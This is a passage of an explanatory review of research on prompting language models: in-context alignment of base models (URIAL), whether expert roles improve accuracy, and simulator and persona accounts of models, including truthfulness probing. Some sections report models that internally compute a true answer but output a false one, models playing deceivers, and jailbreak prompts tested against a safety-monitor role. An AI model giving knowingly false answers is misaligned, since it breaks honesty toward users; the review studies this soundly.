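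Lin and colleagues' second experiment is better evidence because the base models had to write whole answers. Their method, URIAL, gave the models a system prompt and three solved examples, about 1,000 tokens in all. Each example answer began by engaging with the request, usually went on to a numbered list, and ended with a friendly summary. GPT-4 scored the models' answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness and clarity, and ChatGPT scored their safety. The table gives the average scores.

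| Base model | Simple template, no examples | URIAL | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | not given | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

With the smaller Llama model, ordinary examples without the special style raised the average score only to 3.18, so much of URIAL's gain came from showing the model what a chatbot's answer looks like. Some of the gain may also come from the AI judge's bias toward this style, which was modeled on ChatGPT's and GPT-4's, although human judges agreed with the AI judgments 87.8% of the time.

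In one case, the models were asked whether Facebook's parent company had changed its name. The Mistral base model with URIAL correctly named Meta, while the tuned version answered that the name had not changed. Lin and colleagues suggest that tuning can make a model lose knowledge, but they still recommend tuning for tasks such as programming and mathematics.

### The gap that remained

In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024), Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues tried URIAL on more models and on MT-Bench, a test in which each request has a follow-up and an AI judge scores the answers from 1 to 10.

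| Base model | First answer, URIAL | First answer, tuned | Follow-up, URIAL | Follow-up, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, version 0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

The prompted models scored higher than the tuned ones only on first answers, and only for the two base models in the table that Lin and colleagues had also used. From Llama 2 to Llama 3, the first-answer score rose by 1.59 points with tuning but by only 0.10 with URIAL, so the benefit of the developer's training had grown.

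URIAL's examples had no follow-up questions, which partly explains the low scores in that column. With examples of two-part conversations, a smaller Llama model's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.71, about a point below the tuned version's 7.73. Using more than 10 to 30 single-question examples brought little improvement.

When Zhao and colleagues changed parts of the URIAL prompt, the results fitted the view that a prompt is evidence about what comes next. They measured the first answers of another version of Mistral, which scored 6.52 with no examples:

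| What the examples contained | Score |
|---|---|
| Questions with their correct answers | 6.99 |
| Answers without questions | 6.94 |
| Questions without answers | 5.90 |
| Each answer under the wrong question | 5.04 |
| Answers to a different kind of question | 4.13 |

Answers alone worked almost as well as complete examples. A list of questions without answers made the model worse, perhaps because it looks like a text in which nobody answers. The written rules about being helpful and honest had hardly any effect.

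The base model's score without examples is surprisingly high. Zhao and colleagues traced this to the settings, mainly a temperature of zero. The tuned version did about equally well at every temperature they tried, while the base model's performance varied with temperature. Some of the apparent benefit of tuning may therefore come from making the model less vulnerable to unlucky sampling.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, asked how much information has to be added to a base model before it does a task well. They counted everything besides the model itself, in bits: a prompt, some training examples or a set of new parameters, compressed where possible. Their measure is

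C(T_δ | θ) = min { length of P : score of P with model θ ≥ δ }

It is the length of the shortest program P that reaches score δ on task T with access to the model θ. Nobody can compute this minimum exactly, so the researchers looked for short programs that reached δ.

Without any addition, the three base models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K's arithmetic problems. Adding a program of 4,358 bits, less text than a short paragraph, brought the largest, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%. Following precise instructions took larger additions. All three models needed slightly over a megabyte to reach their best scores on IFEval, a test with requirements that software can check. In general, prompts gave modest gains when the additions were smallest, and training on examples or adding new parameters did better when they were larger.

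After the developers' own training, such additions were almost unnecessary, and anything beyond about a kilobyte made little difference. The training also raised the best score the researchers could get. For SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, that score on IFEval rose from 49.6% to 70.5%. The developers had included training material for these tests, which could explain part of the gain.

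*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) also found that tuning changed more than style. Base models given only the simple changes of word choice that come with tuning still did worse than the tuned models, especially on arithmetic and *TruthfulQA*. Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that this method changed only the last layer of the network, and that other small additions work better. But their own results for SmolLM3 still show a gap of more than 20 points on following instructions.

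### Do recent base models answer bare questions?

Many recent base models answer bare questions, often because their developers put instructions and answers into the training text. Arcee AI's *Trinity Large* announces three versions of one model, including TrueBase, an early version trained without any instruction data. Arcee AI says on the model's page that most companies' base models include such data. For example, Olmo 3's developers followed the main part of the base model's training with a stage on 100 billion tokens of selected text, about 6% of which came from collections of instructions and answers (*Olmo 3*, 2025).

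The Qwen2.5 base models, which answered every bare mathematics problem, probably belong to the same group. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) attributes their ability to follow instructions to the large amount of AI-written text in their training data. Standard prompting aids for base models can lower these models' scores. Liu and colleagues found that adding four solved examples to the prompt reduced Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score from 38.2% to 23.8%.

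Chatbot transcripts on the web could have a similar effect without anyone intending it. Šekrst tested this by comparing OLMo 2 with Pythia, a model trained on text collected before such transcripts were common. The phrase "as an AI language model" never occurs in the 383 billion tokens of Pythia's training text. It occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in a collection similar to OLMo 2's training text, and about 2,664 times per billion in the examples later used to tune OLMo 2.

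The base version of OLMo 2 mostly learned to write about chatbots, though Šekrst had expected it to pick up their manner from the web. It mentioned an AI in the third person in 29% of its completions. It rarely wrote as an AI, and 74% of the completions in which it did came from prompts that asked it to continue a story about a chatbot. After a plain "Q:" and "A:" prompt, it wrote as an AI 0.8% of the time. Tuning on about 0.65 billion tokens changed this, though four trillion tokens of training had not.

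Applied to the horse example, this means that web transcripts gave the model another kind of document to continue, but a bare question was still weak evidence that the text was a transcript. This is the most direct test so far, though it measured whether a small model described itself as an AI, not whether it answered ordinary questions. A larger model trained on newer web text might behave differently.

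Some researchers still prefer base models because they want text that doesn't read like an assistant wrote it. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) uses them to imitate Reddit users. The prompt contains the title of a discussion and the earlier posts with their usernames, but no instructions. It ends with the next person's username and a colon, and the model writes that person's post.

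## Does telling a present-day model that it is an expert improve its answers?

Telling a present-day model that it is an expert usually doesn't make its answers more accurate. In 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared, researchers reported gains, some of them large. Later tests with many more roles and models mostly found no improvement in accuracy, and several found losses. Roles still change how an answer reads, and some of the early tests measured that instead of accuracy.

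### Early gains on chat models

Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*, gave the MMLU exam to Vicuna-13B, an open chat model. Each prompt asked which answer the model would choose if it were, for example, a high school computer science expert. Vicuna did best as an expert in the exact subject of the question, worse as an expert in a related subject, and worse still as an expert in an unrelated one. The other roles were neutral, such as "student" and "average person". Every prompt assigned a role, so the study doesn't show whether a matching role works better than asking the question without one.

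In another experiment, ChatGPT described kinds of birds and cars without naming them, and an image-recognition model used the descriptions to identify photographs. The descriptions worked about twice as well when ChatGPT played a bird expert describing birds and a car mechanic describing cars as when the roles were swapped. The role's age made a bigger difference. The image model identified about 4% of the cars from the descriptions ChatGPT wrote as a two-year-old, and 54.9% from those it wrote as a 20-year-old. ChatGPT had the same knowledge of cars both times, so a role can keep much of a model's knowledge out of its answers.

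Soon afterwards, *ExpertPrompting* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) automated the choice of expert, much as the Expert Generator had done for GPT-3. GPT-3.5 first described an ideal person to answer each request, then answered with that description in its prompt. GPT-4 compared these answers with ones written without a description, for 500 requests. It preferred the expert answer 48.5% of the time and the plain one 23%.

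Part of that lead may come from length, since the expert answers averaged 138 words and the plain ones 108, and AI judges tend to favour longer answers. The descriptions could also supply some of the answer. For a request to describe the structure of an atom, the description of the physicist already included protons, neutrons, a central nucleus and electrons in shells. A fixed line telling the model to imagine being an expert in the field left the average length almost unchanged, at 109 words.

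*Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting* (Kong, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest early gains in accuracy. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 its role in two messages before the question. In the first, the user told the model that it was an excellent maths teacher. The second was a cheerful acceptance, which the researchers had picked from several the model wrote. Accuracy rose from 53.5% to 63.8% on AQuA, a set of algebra problems. It rose from 23.8% to 84.2% on joining the last letters of several words, where the role was a teacher of that exercise.

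Most of the improvement came from getting the model to write out its steps. In the three of the 12 tests where GPT-3.5 didn't do this on its own, the role added 41 points on average, compared with about 3 in the other nine. The phrase "Let's think step by step" also produced large gains in those three tests, and in two of them it raised scores more than the role did.

Kong and colleagues then compared different roles on AQuA and on SVAMP, a set of short arithmetic stories:

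| Role | AQuA | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|
| Maths teacher | 63.8% | 83.8% |
| Mathematician | 60.2% | 82.3% |
| Police officer | 59.8% | 82.3% |
| Farmer | 59.8% | 82.2% |
| Doctor | 56.3% | 74.4% |
| Writer | 55.5% | 82.0% |
| None | 53.5% | 75.3% |
| Careless student | 51.6% | 68.7% |
| Beginner at maths | 45.3% | 72.9% |

The bottom two rows fit the idea that a role selects a kind of author, but the police officer and the farmer did about as well as the mathematician, which doesn't fit. The two-message format probably accounts for much of the gain. A single line saying "you are a math teacher" raised the AQuA score only to 57.1%, and the 63.8% came from the best of four versions of the teacher prompt compared on that test.

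### Tests with many roles

In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) collected 162 roles, from lawyer and ecologist to mother and stranger. The 2024 version tested nine open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, on 2,410 MMLU questions. No role significantly improved accuracy over the prompt without one, most made no significant difference, and some lowered it. None of the 162 roles had a significant effect on two of the Qwen2.5 models, those with 7 and 72 billion parameters.

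Matching the role to the subject helped very little. The lawyer role led to better answers on legal questions than the doctor role did, for example, but across all subjects the advantage of a matching role was about 0.4 percentage points.

Using the correct answers to pick the best role for each question raised scores considerably, but luck could produce the same result. If each role independently had a 2% chance of turning a particular wrong answer into a right one, for reasons unrelated to expertise, the chance that at least one of the 162 would do so is 1 − 0.98¹⁶², or about 96%. Zheng and colleagues also trained programs to pick a role without seeing the answer. Most of these did only slightly better than picking at random, and on Qwen they did worse. If particular experts suited particular questions, a program should have been able to learn at least some of the pattern.

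*Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* tested the same number of roles, though a different set, on seven models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On MMLU as a whole, the prompt without a role ranked above every role when the researchers averaged over the models. Expert roles did better on narrow subjects. The psychologist ranked first on psychology questions, and the best of the legal and technical roles beat the plain prompt in their own subjects. The typical legal or technical role did not, so a user would have had to know which one to choose. No medical role beat the plain prompt on health questions.

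The choice of persona also affected GPT-4 much less than GPT-3.5. Averaged over three tests, the gap between the best and worst personas was 4.6 points for GPT-4 and 20.8 points for GPT-3.5.

*A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff, 2024) tested expert roles on some of the strongest commercial models of the time, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro. It used 750 reasoning questions, selected by hand to avoid faulty ones. Across six models, the role raised accuracy by an average of 1%, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.21). This result is compatible with no effect or with a gain of perhaps 3 points, but not with the gains reported in 2023.

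They present this as a failure to replicate *ExpertPrompting*, but that study measured which answer GPT-4 preferred, so both results could be right. They also found no average gain from "Let's think step by step". If most of the role's benefit in 2023 came from making a model write out its steps, that benefit would disappear in models that do so anyway. Their tests date from June 2024. Today's leading models are much stronger and often reason before they answer, so a role should help them even less, though results from older models can't establish this.

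### Names and favourite colours

Roles often include details irrelevant to the task, such as a name. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested such details alongside expert roles on nine open models and 27 sets of questions. Some expert roles stayed the same for a whole subject. A model wrote others for each question at three levels of specificity, such as an expert in history, in ancient history or in Minoan civilisation.

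The expert roles helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. The best results were for Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, where experts at the middle level of detail improved accuracy in 37% of the tasks and reduced it in none. But the most specialised experts reduced the accuracy of Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters in 22% of the tasks and improved it in half as many.

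Some of these expert roles contained hints about how to do the task. One task gave the model a passage that contradicted well-known facts and asked it to answer from the passage. The fixed role for this task was an expert in "applying contextual information", which tells the model what to do. One of the examples used to generate other roles was more explicit and described an expert who follows the passage even when it contradicts prior knowledge. Expert roles never harmed any model on this task, but that isn't evidence that expertise helped.

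Each irrelevant detail was a single sentence giving the model one of 12 names, such as Gustavo or Yumi, or one of six favourite colours. These details had a significant effect in 14% to 59% of the tasks, usually for the worse, and the largest loss was almost 30 percentage points.

These figures overstate the effect of a typical name, because Luz de Araujo and colleagues scored each task by its worst name or colour. Even if names had no effect, each might have a 2.5% chance of appearing significantly harmful. With 12 independent chances, at least one would appear harmful in 26% of the tasks. But chance doesn't explain the whole result, because names and colours also lowered accuracy in the researchers' statistical model of the average effect of each kind of persona, while the more specialised experts raised it.

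Larger models were no more robust to these details. Adding an instruction to ignore attributes irrelevant to the task helped the models with at least 70 billion parameters but made the smaller ones worse.

### When an expert role lowers accuracy

The clearest report of harm is *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026). Accuracy on MMLU was 71.6% without a role, 68.0% with a role of about five tokens, such as "You are a mathematician", and 66.3% with a description of about 150 tokens. On MT-Bench's ten-point scale, the long descriptions raised scores by 0.65 points for extracting information and 0.60 for science questions, but lowered the coding score by 0.65.

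Hu and colleagues explain this by the two stages of training. A model gets its knowledge from predicting text and learns style, format and caution from instruction training. They suggest that a role pushes the model further towards following instructions, which improves the form of an answer but interferes with recall. A longer role description should then improve form more and interfere with recall more. Models trained to follow system prompts closely should also be affected more, and Llama 3.1, which is such a model, did lose far more accuracy than Mistral.

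The detailed results make this explanation doubtful. For two of MMLU's four subject groups, the researchers had no matching expert and used a "helpful assistant" role instead. The table shows accuracy without and with the role.

| Subject group | Role | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Mistral, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | Expert | 68.3% → 68.3% | 58.9% → 45.1% | 50.9% → 48.4% |
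| Humanities | Expert | 63.6% → 63.6% | 65.1% → 50.6% | 54.6% → 54.4% |
| Social sciences | Helpful assistant | 82.7% → 78.1% | 77.3% → 21.8% | 69.5% → 66.3% |
| Other | Helpful assistant | 76.4% → 70.7% | 74.2% → 68.0% | 67.1% → 66.4% |

All of Qwen's loss comes from the two groups where it wasn't playing an expert. Its default system prompt already calls it a helpful assistant, so the prompts in those groups just gave it a longer version of its usual role. Llama's 21.8% is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Trouble recalling facts would push its score towards 25%, so a likelier cause is that the role made some answer letters more probable regardless of the question, like the biases in GPT-3 that contextual calibration corrects. The test compared the probabilities of A, B, C and D, so it couldn't distinguish this bias from a loss of knowledge.

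When Hu and colleagues replaced Llama's default system prompt with an empty one, the model's MMLU score fell from 68.4% to 64.0%. If the expert role also replaced the default prompt, some of the loss seen with the role came from removing that prompt rather than from adding the role.

The gains on written answers are also uncertain. Each MT-Bench category has only ten questions, and the changes are small compared with the margins of error. Qwen's coding score, for instance, was 7.40 ± 0.58 without the role and 6.75 ± 1.0 with it. Mistral's scores fell in all eight categories, including writing and extraction, which should have improved if the explanation were right.

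An AI judge can also rate an answer higher because it sounds expert. In one part of the study, Mistral graded its own answers and preferred the mathematician's version in 68 of 100 comparisons. But when a stronger model graded Mistral's answers to the MT-Bench maths questions, the role lowered the score from 9.05 to 6.10. On a question about the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice, Mistral correctly answered 35/36 without a role, since only a double one falls short, but wrongly counted nine successful outcomes when answering as a mathematician.

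The losses on MMLU don't depend on a judge, and Llama's are too large to be chance. But the tested models are small, and the results don't show that the claim of expertise caused the losses.

### Why a good role adds little and a bad one can cost a lot

In the earlier calculation with two kinds of author, accuracy was 0.60 + 0.35 × s, where s is the chance that the model answers as an expert would. Suppose instruction training has already raised s to 0.95. Accuracy is then 93.25%, and an expert role that raised s to 1 would add only 1.75 points, a tenth of the gain in that example. A role that lowered s to 0.2 would reduce accuracy by about 26 points.

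This explanation fits much of the evidence. Developers train chat models to answer every question carefully, so telling one to be careful and knowledgeable adds little. Telling it to be a two-year-old or a careless student can still make its performance much worse. The explanation may also account for why fixed roles for whole subjects did so little while some roles written for a particular question helped, since those can contain information about the task as well as the author.

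The calculation doesn't explain why a sensible expert role would lower accuracy, since such a role shouldn't make an expert's answer less likely. It might do so, however, if it makes the prompt resemble fiction. A long description of a distinguished scholar, like an extravagant role for GPT-3, may read like the start of a role-playing game, where staying in character matters more than being right. Mentioning a favourite colour could have the same effect, since people include such details when they invent a character.

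Another possibility is that small models react badly to almost any extra text. The small Llama model whose scores fell most in the tests by Hu and colleagues also did so badly with stray quotation marks and blank lines in *Brittlebench*. But the content of the added text also matters. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* used 30 versions of "helpful assistant" as a control, and scores varied less among them than among the real personas, mostly staying close to the score without a role. Separating the two explanations would require testing roles and meaningless sentences of the same length on the same questions, and correcting for models' preference for certain answer letters.

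### What a role still changes

Roles have clearer effects on tone, detail and format. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 open-ended questions with and without a role. One role prompt only called the model an expert in the field. For another, a search program and a second model chose the most suitable of 38 detailed roles. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the answers from 1 to 5 without being shown which prompt had produced them.

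| Quality | No role | General expert | Selected role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of expertise | 3.64 | 3.82 | 3.92 |
| Clarity | 4.90 | 4.72 | 4.55 |
| Accuracy | 4.05 | 4.05 | 4.01 |
| Safety | 4.69 | 4.63 | 4.81 |
| Average of all six qualities | 4.39 | 4.37 | 4.38 |

The averages are almost equal because the gain in depth and the loss in clarity nearly cancel out. Answers with a selected role were longer, with more warnings and technical terms. This raised the average slightly, from 4.38 to 4.40, when someone wanted advice, for instance about three days of chest pain, but lowered it from 4.44 to 4.32 when someone wanted an explanation, such as how higher interest rates reduce inflation.

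An expert role doesn't have to make answers less clear. Xiao and colleagues wrote the detailed roles to encourage professional terminology, and the model used it. A role that described a doctor who is good at explaining things to patients might have led to different scores. The judge was also a language model, which may rate answers as deeper when they use technical language.

A direct request for a particular format may work as well as a role. In one example from Hu and colleagues, Qwen drafted an email asking a supervisor for feedback on a financial report. When told to act as a professional writer, it added a subject line and three numbered questions, and the score rose from 7 to 9. A user who already wants a subject line and numbered questions can ask for them. The role is more useful when the user knows what kind of person would write a good email but not what that person would include.

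A role can also make a model more cautious. When a model was given a long description of a safety monitor as its role, it refused 56 of 79 prompts designed to get around safety training (70.9%), up from 42 (53.2%).

Describing the reader often sets the level of an answer better than describing the writer, and it seems to have little effect on accuracy. Zheng and colleagues found that prompts beginning "You are talking to" did slightly better than those beginning "You are". Vaugrante and colleagues put a short biography of the user before each question. Accuracy fell by about 1% whether the user was very educated or very uneducated, and neither drop was statistically significant. Someone who has to explain to a nine-year-old why bread goes stale can therefore mention the child's age in the prompt without telling the model that it is a food chemist.

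## What do these effects show about what a language model is?

The effects of roles, hints and bare questions show that a language model fits its text to whoever seems to be writing it, but they don't show how. Some researchers think the model has learned what different kinds of writers believe and want, while others think it has learned only which words go together. Both groups expect many of the same completions, so the most useful evidence comes from experiments that examine models' internal workings or control their training text.

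### A simulator and its characters

In September 2022 a writer called janus argued that GPT models are simulators. Earlier writers on AI safety had imagined agents that pursue a goal on their own, genies that carry out orders, and oracles that answer questions. Alexander writes in *Janus' Simulators* that janus thought GPT was none of these. In this view, the model produces characters that may have goals or answer questions, but it is not itself one of them.

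Calling GPT-3 a "simulator" means that it continues a text, and the result can resemble the behavior of a person with a plan for a while. The word can mislead if readers take it to mean that GPT-3 contains a working copy of the world. A good simulator also has to write foolish lines for a foolish character, because clever lines would be a bad prediction of the text.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) describes the same process as role play. Murray Shanahan of DeepMind wrote it with McDonell and Reynolds, who had earlier written the Expert Generator template for GPT-3. The paper compares a chatbot to a performer in improvised theatre. The model begins with every character that fits the prompt and rules some out as the text grows, whereas an actor in a scripted play knows the part beforehand.

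Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks some yes-or-no questions, then gives up and asks what the object was. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. Suppose that, given those answers, the chatbot has a 50% chance of naming a horse, 30% a cow and 20% a bear. Two runs will then name different animals 62% of the time. A person who had chosen an animal at the start would name the same one every time. Shanahan and colleagues give no figures for real chatbots, and they point out that a model with hidden notes could write an object down and keep to it.

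Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, makes the more limited claim that a model sometimes infers a rough, partial version of a writer's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that this affects what it writes next. In one of his prompts for text-davinci-002, Pat is about to see a bowling ball and a leaf dropped in a vacuum chamber. When the prompt called Pat a physicist, the model wrote that Pat expects them to fall at the same rate. When the prompt said Pat had never seen the demonstration, the model wrote that Pat expects the ball to land first, and added that this is incorrect. The model could therefore produce a mistaken person's answer even though it could also produce the correct one.

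Andreas also describes a failure by the same model. Given a sentence about someone who never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, the model continued by explaining that she always made it for them when they were a child. No writer with consistent beliefs would produce both statements.

### Words without a world

Marcus and Davis would expect contradictions like this one. They compare GPT-3's method to cutting and pasting on a huge scale, and write that it learns "correlations between words, and nothing more". In one of their tests, a lawyer due in court finds a stain on his suit trousers, but his French designer bathing suit is clean. In GPT-3's continuation, he wears the bathing suit to court. Marcus and Davis think the words "your bathing suit is clean" were enough to suggest the bathing suit as a substitute. As with the juice story, a defender could say GPT-3 had recognised the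 opening of a comedy.

Emily Bender and colleagues made a related criticism in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). Andreas cites them among those who think language models lack communicative intent, which means the models aren't trying to tell the reader anything. One reason for this view is that the training text comes from many unreliable writers who share no coherent viewpoint.

Douglas Summers-Stay, who ran the prompts for Marcus and Davis, compared GPT-3 to an "improv actor who is totally dedicated to their craft, never breaks character", has never left home and knows the world only from books. Such an actor makes things up when they don't know something, so nobody should take medical advice from one who is playing a doctor.

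Marcus and Davis quote this comparison to support their case, but it is almost the same as Shanahan and colleagues' comparison to improvised theatre. The two sides mainly disagree about what the actor could have learned from the books. Someone who had read every medical textbook would often give good advice while playing a doctor, but would invent the rest just as confidently. So Summers-Stay's warning about trust holds even if GPT-3 knows a great deal.

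### What prompts alone can decide

| Part of the prompt | Expected if the model has learned about writers | Expected if it has learned only word patterns |
|---|---|---|
| A bare question | Text from any document that could contain the question | Words that often follow similar words |
| A role | Changes in what the speaker gets right, even on subjects the prompt doesn't mention | Changes in vocabulary and tone, with little effect on accuracy |
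| Permission to say "I don't know" | Refusals where the described speaker wouldn't know | Refusals where the question has an unusual combination of words |

Bare questions decide nothing, since a list of further requests after the one about the moon landing fits both columns.

The results from prompts that let GPT-3 decline to answer favour the word-pattern account. A model with a good grasp of what a knowledgeable speaker would say shouldn't have rejected Davis's question about Muses and planets or Sabeti's question about hard drives.

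The evidence on roles is mixed. Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples, which fits the view that models learn about writers. The chess models support this view more clearly, because researchers found an estimate of the players' skill inside them. GPT-3.5's algebra scores count against it, since the model did about as well in the role of a farmer as in the role of a mathematician.

Both accounts are also easy to fit to an answer after seeing it. Someone can explain any wrong answer by saying that GPT-3 was playing a person who gets it wrong, or any right answer by saying that the right words happened to go together in the training text. Either account is worth testing only where it rules out some results beforehand.

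The strict claim that GPT-3 never infers anything about the world can be tested, and experiments on other models count against it. Andreas describes one by Li and colleagues (2021) on two language models given text adventures and descriptions of simple laboratory work. A simple classifier could identify an object's state, such as whether a beaker was empty, from the models' internal activity with up to 97% accuracy, even when the text only implied that state. When the researchers replaced the activity for a full beaker with that for an empty one, the models stopped writing instructions to pour it out. Andreas notes that models still have trouble with negation, and doesn't rule out a future explanation based only on patterns in the text.

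### "It wasn't trying to be right"

Alexander retells a story from janus about a user who asked GPT a question and got a stupid answer, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer it and got a smart one. Alexander writes that GPT "wasn't even trying to answer the question" the first time, because it was completing a text about the question. Summers-Stay similarly wrote that GPT-3 doesn't "care" about getting the right answer, though one of them was excusing a failure and the other was warning against trusting the model.

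The remark is true as a description of training. For each token, training penalises the model by

penalty = −log₂ P(the token that actually came next)

This is measured in bits. The formula has no term for truth. As an invented example, suppose that each claim is one token, and that half of the pages about broken mirrors come from careful writers, who make the true claim 90% of the time, and half from careless writers, who make it 10% of the time.

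| Probability the model gives to the true claim | Average penalty |
|---|---|
| 99% on every page | 3.33 bits |
| 50% on every page | 1.00 bit |
| 90% on careful pages and 10% on careless ones | 0.47 bits |

The model that always gives the true claim predicts text worst. To predict it best, a model has to learn which claim careful writers make and detect whether the page it is continuing was written carefully. Training therefore rewards a model for learning the true claim, but also for not producing it on carelessly written pages.

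On a carelessly written page, this best model writes the false claim nine times out of ten, even though it has learned the true one. A model that never learned the true claim would also write the false one. The explanation that GPT-3 "wasn't trying to be right" fits both models, so we can't tell from it whether GPT-3 had learned the true claim.

The goal of predicting text does not limit a model to what the writers could do. Suppose a page gives the number 8,633 and then its prime factors, 89 and 97. The writer may have started with the two primes and multiplied them, but a model has to factorise the number to predict them, which is harder than multiplying.

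Shanahan and colleagues suggest distinguishing kinds of false answers by generating the answer many times. The answers will vary widely if the model is making something up, but will stay much the same if it is playing an honest speaker with false or outdated information. Their example is a model trained before the 2022 football World Cup that still names France as champions. A model playing a deceiver may also be consistent, but it should change its story to suit what each listener knows. The test needs a temperature above zero, and it can't distinguish a learned falsehood from a role that calls for one, such as a conspiracy theorist, unless the tester changes the role.

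### Do models represent a truthful kind of speaker?

If a model distinguishes careful writers from careless ones, researchers should be able to find that distinction inside it. Andreas tested this on a small scale with an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another, and a third believed both, even where they conflicted. He generated 10,000 short articles without naming their authors and trained a small network to predict the text.

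The encyclopedia's articles contradicted one another, but the network learned to keep each article consistent. A simple classifier identified the kind of author from the network's internal activity at the fifth token of an article 98% of the time, when guessing would have been right a third of the time. When Andreas started the network with the average activity from one kind of article, it wrote that kind 89% of the time. This is a counterexample to the argument that contradictory training text must prevent a model from representing a coherent viewpoint. It doesn't show that the network had a viewpoint of its own, and Andreas says it clearly did not.

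He also cites a 2017 experiment with real text. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. One of its 4,096 units distinguished favourable reviews from unfavourable ones with 92% accuracy, and the researchers could make the network write either kind by fixing that unit's value.

Truthfulness is harder to study, because true statements on different subjects have no words in common. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023), Joshi, Rando and colleagues suggest that a model can group truthful writers by other features, such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts. They tested this on Alpaca, an instruction-tuned open model, with questions from *TruthfulQA*.

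They first looked for signs of truthfulness before Alpaca had written anything. A classifier predicted whether the coming answer would be truthful, using Alpaca's internal activity after it had processed only the question. The classifier's F1, a score that combines missed cases and false alarms, was about 65%, and its accuracy was at most about 70%. This is a modest result because Alpaca's answers were untruthful about 61% of the time in a related test, so always predicting "untruthful" would have been right nearly as often. The question's style or a false assumption in it can also indicate whether the answer will be truthful.

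Their other experiment is more informative. They trained copies of Alpaca on true or false answers to some of the questions, then tested them on 164 others that shared no facts with the first group. They trained two more copies on TriviaQA and MS MARCO, ordinary collections of questions with few popular misconceptions. The table gives the percentage of truthful answers.

| Further training | *TruthfulQA*, AI judge | *TruthfulQA*, human judges | Other misconceptions, human judges |
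|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 | 31.7 | 54.2 |
| True answers | 74.4 | 58.0 | 59.4 |
| False answers | 9.8 | 6.7 | 30.7 |
| TriviaQA | 24.4 | 15.2 | 45.3 |
| MS MARCO | 37.8 | 21.3 | 49.2 |

Training Alpaca on true answers to unrelated questions nearly doubled the share of its answers that were truthful, while training it to answer ordinary questions did not help. Training on a fifth of the questions helped as much as training on four fifths. This suggests that the training changed the kind of speaker Alpaca imitated more than the facts it had learned.

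In the last column, which covers 83 questions from a different source, training on true answers raised the score by only about 5 points, with a margin of error of about 10, so only the drop after training on false answers is clear. Joshi and colleagues warn that many *TruthfulQA* questions contain a false assumption, so "no" is often correct. Alpaca may have learned to disagree with the question, which would help less on other tests. The researchers themselves judged the answers in the columns for human judges.

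The researchers invented a kind of arithmetic so that they could control the training text completely. Each symbol had a true meaning, such as addition, and a false one, such as subtraction, and each equation began with the name of its writer. In one version, some writers nearly always used the true meanings and others nearly always used the false ones. When a small network trained on this text was tested on symbols that a writer had never used before, it predicted true answers for truthful writers and false answers for untruthful ones. In another version, no group of writers was truthful about everything, and the network's predictions did not differ in this way.

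Just before the network gave an answer for the least truthful writer, a classifier could recover the false answer from the network's activity 96.4% of the time and the true answer 92.7% of the time. The comparison figures, for answers to an unrelated calculation, were 24.6% and 47.8%. The network had apparently computed both answers and then output the one that suited the writer.

A network can therefore contain the true answer while giving a false one. Joshi and colleagues note that their arithmetic data differs from ordinary text in that the writer's name came before every equation, and true and false answers were equally easy to compute. The experiment shows that text prediction can produce such a mechanism, but not that GPT-3 used it when it repeated a myth.

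### Is a trained assistant still a character?

Shanahan and colleagues were writing about base models, and said it was unclear how further training would affect their account. Alexander answers that training punishes the simulator for producing bad characters until the only character it produces is a helpful, harmless and honest assistant.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) develop this view in *The Persona Selection Model*, published on Anthropic's alignment blog. They argue that a model learns to simulate many characters when it learns to predict text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They credit the idea to Andreas, janus, and Shanahan and colleagues, among others.

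As part of their evidence, Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "Please write me a poem about cats" without the chat template. It closed the quotation mark and continued with the technical data found at the end of a Jupyter notebook, a computer code file. GPT-3 produced the same kind of completion when it followed the request about the moon landing with a list of other requests, but Claude Opus 4.6 is a commercial assistant released in 2026. Marks and colleagues report that this behavior is typical, which agrees with Šekrst's results for the much smaller OLMo 2.

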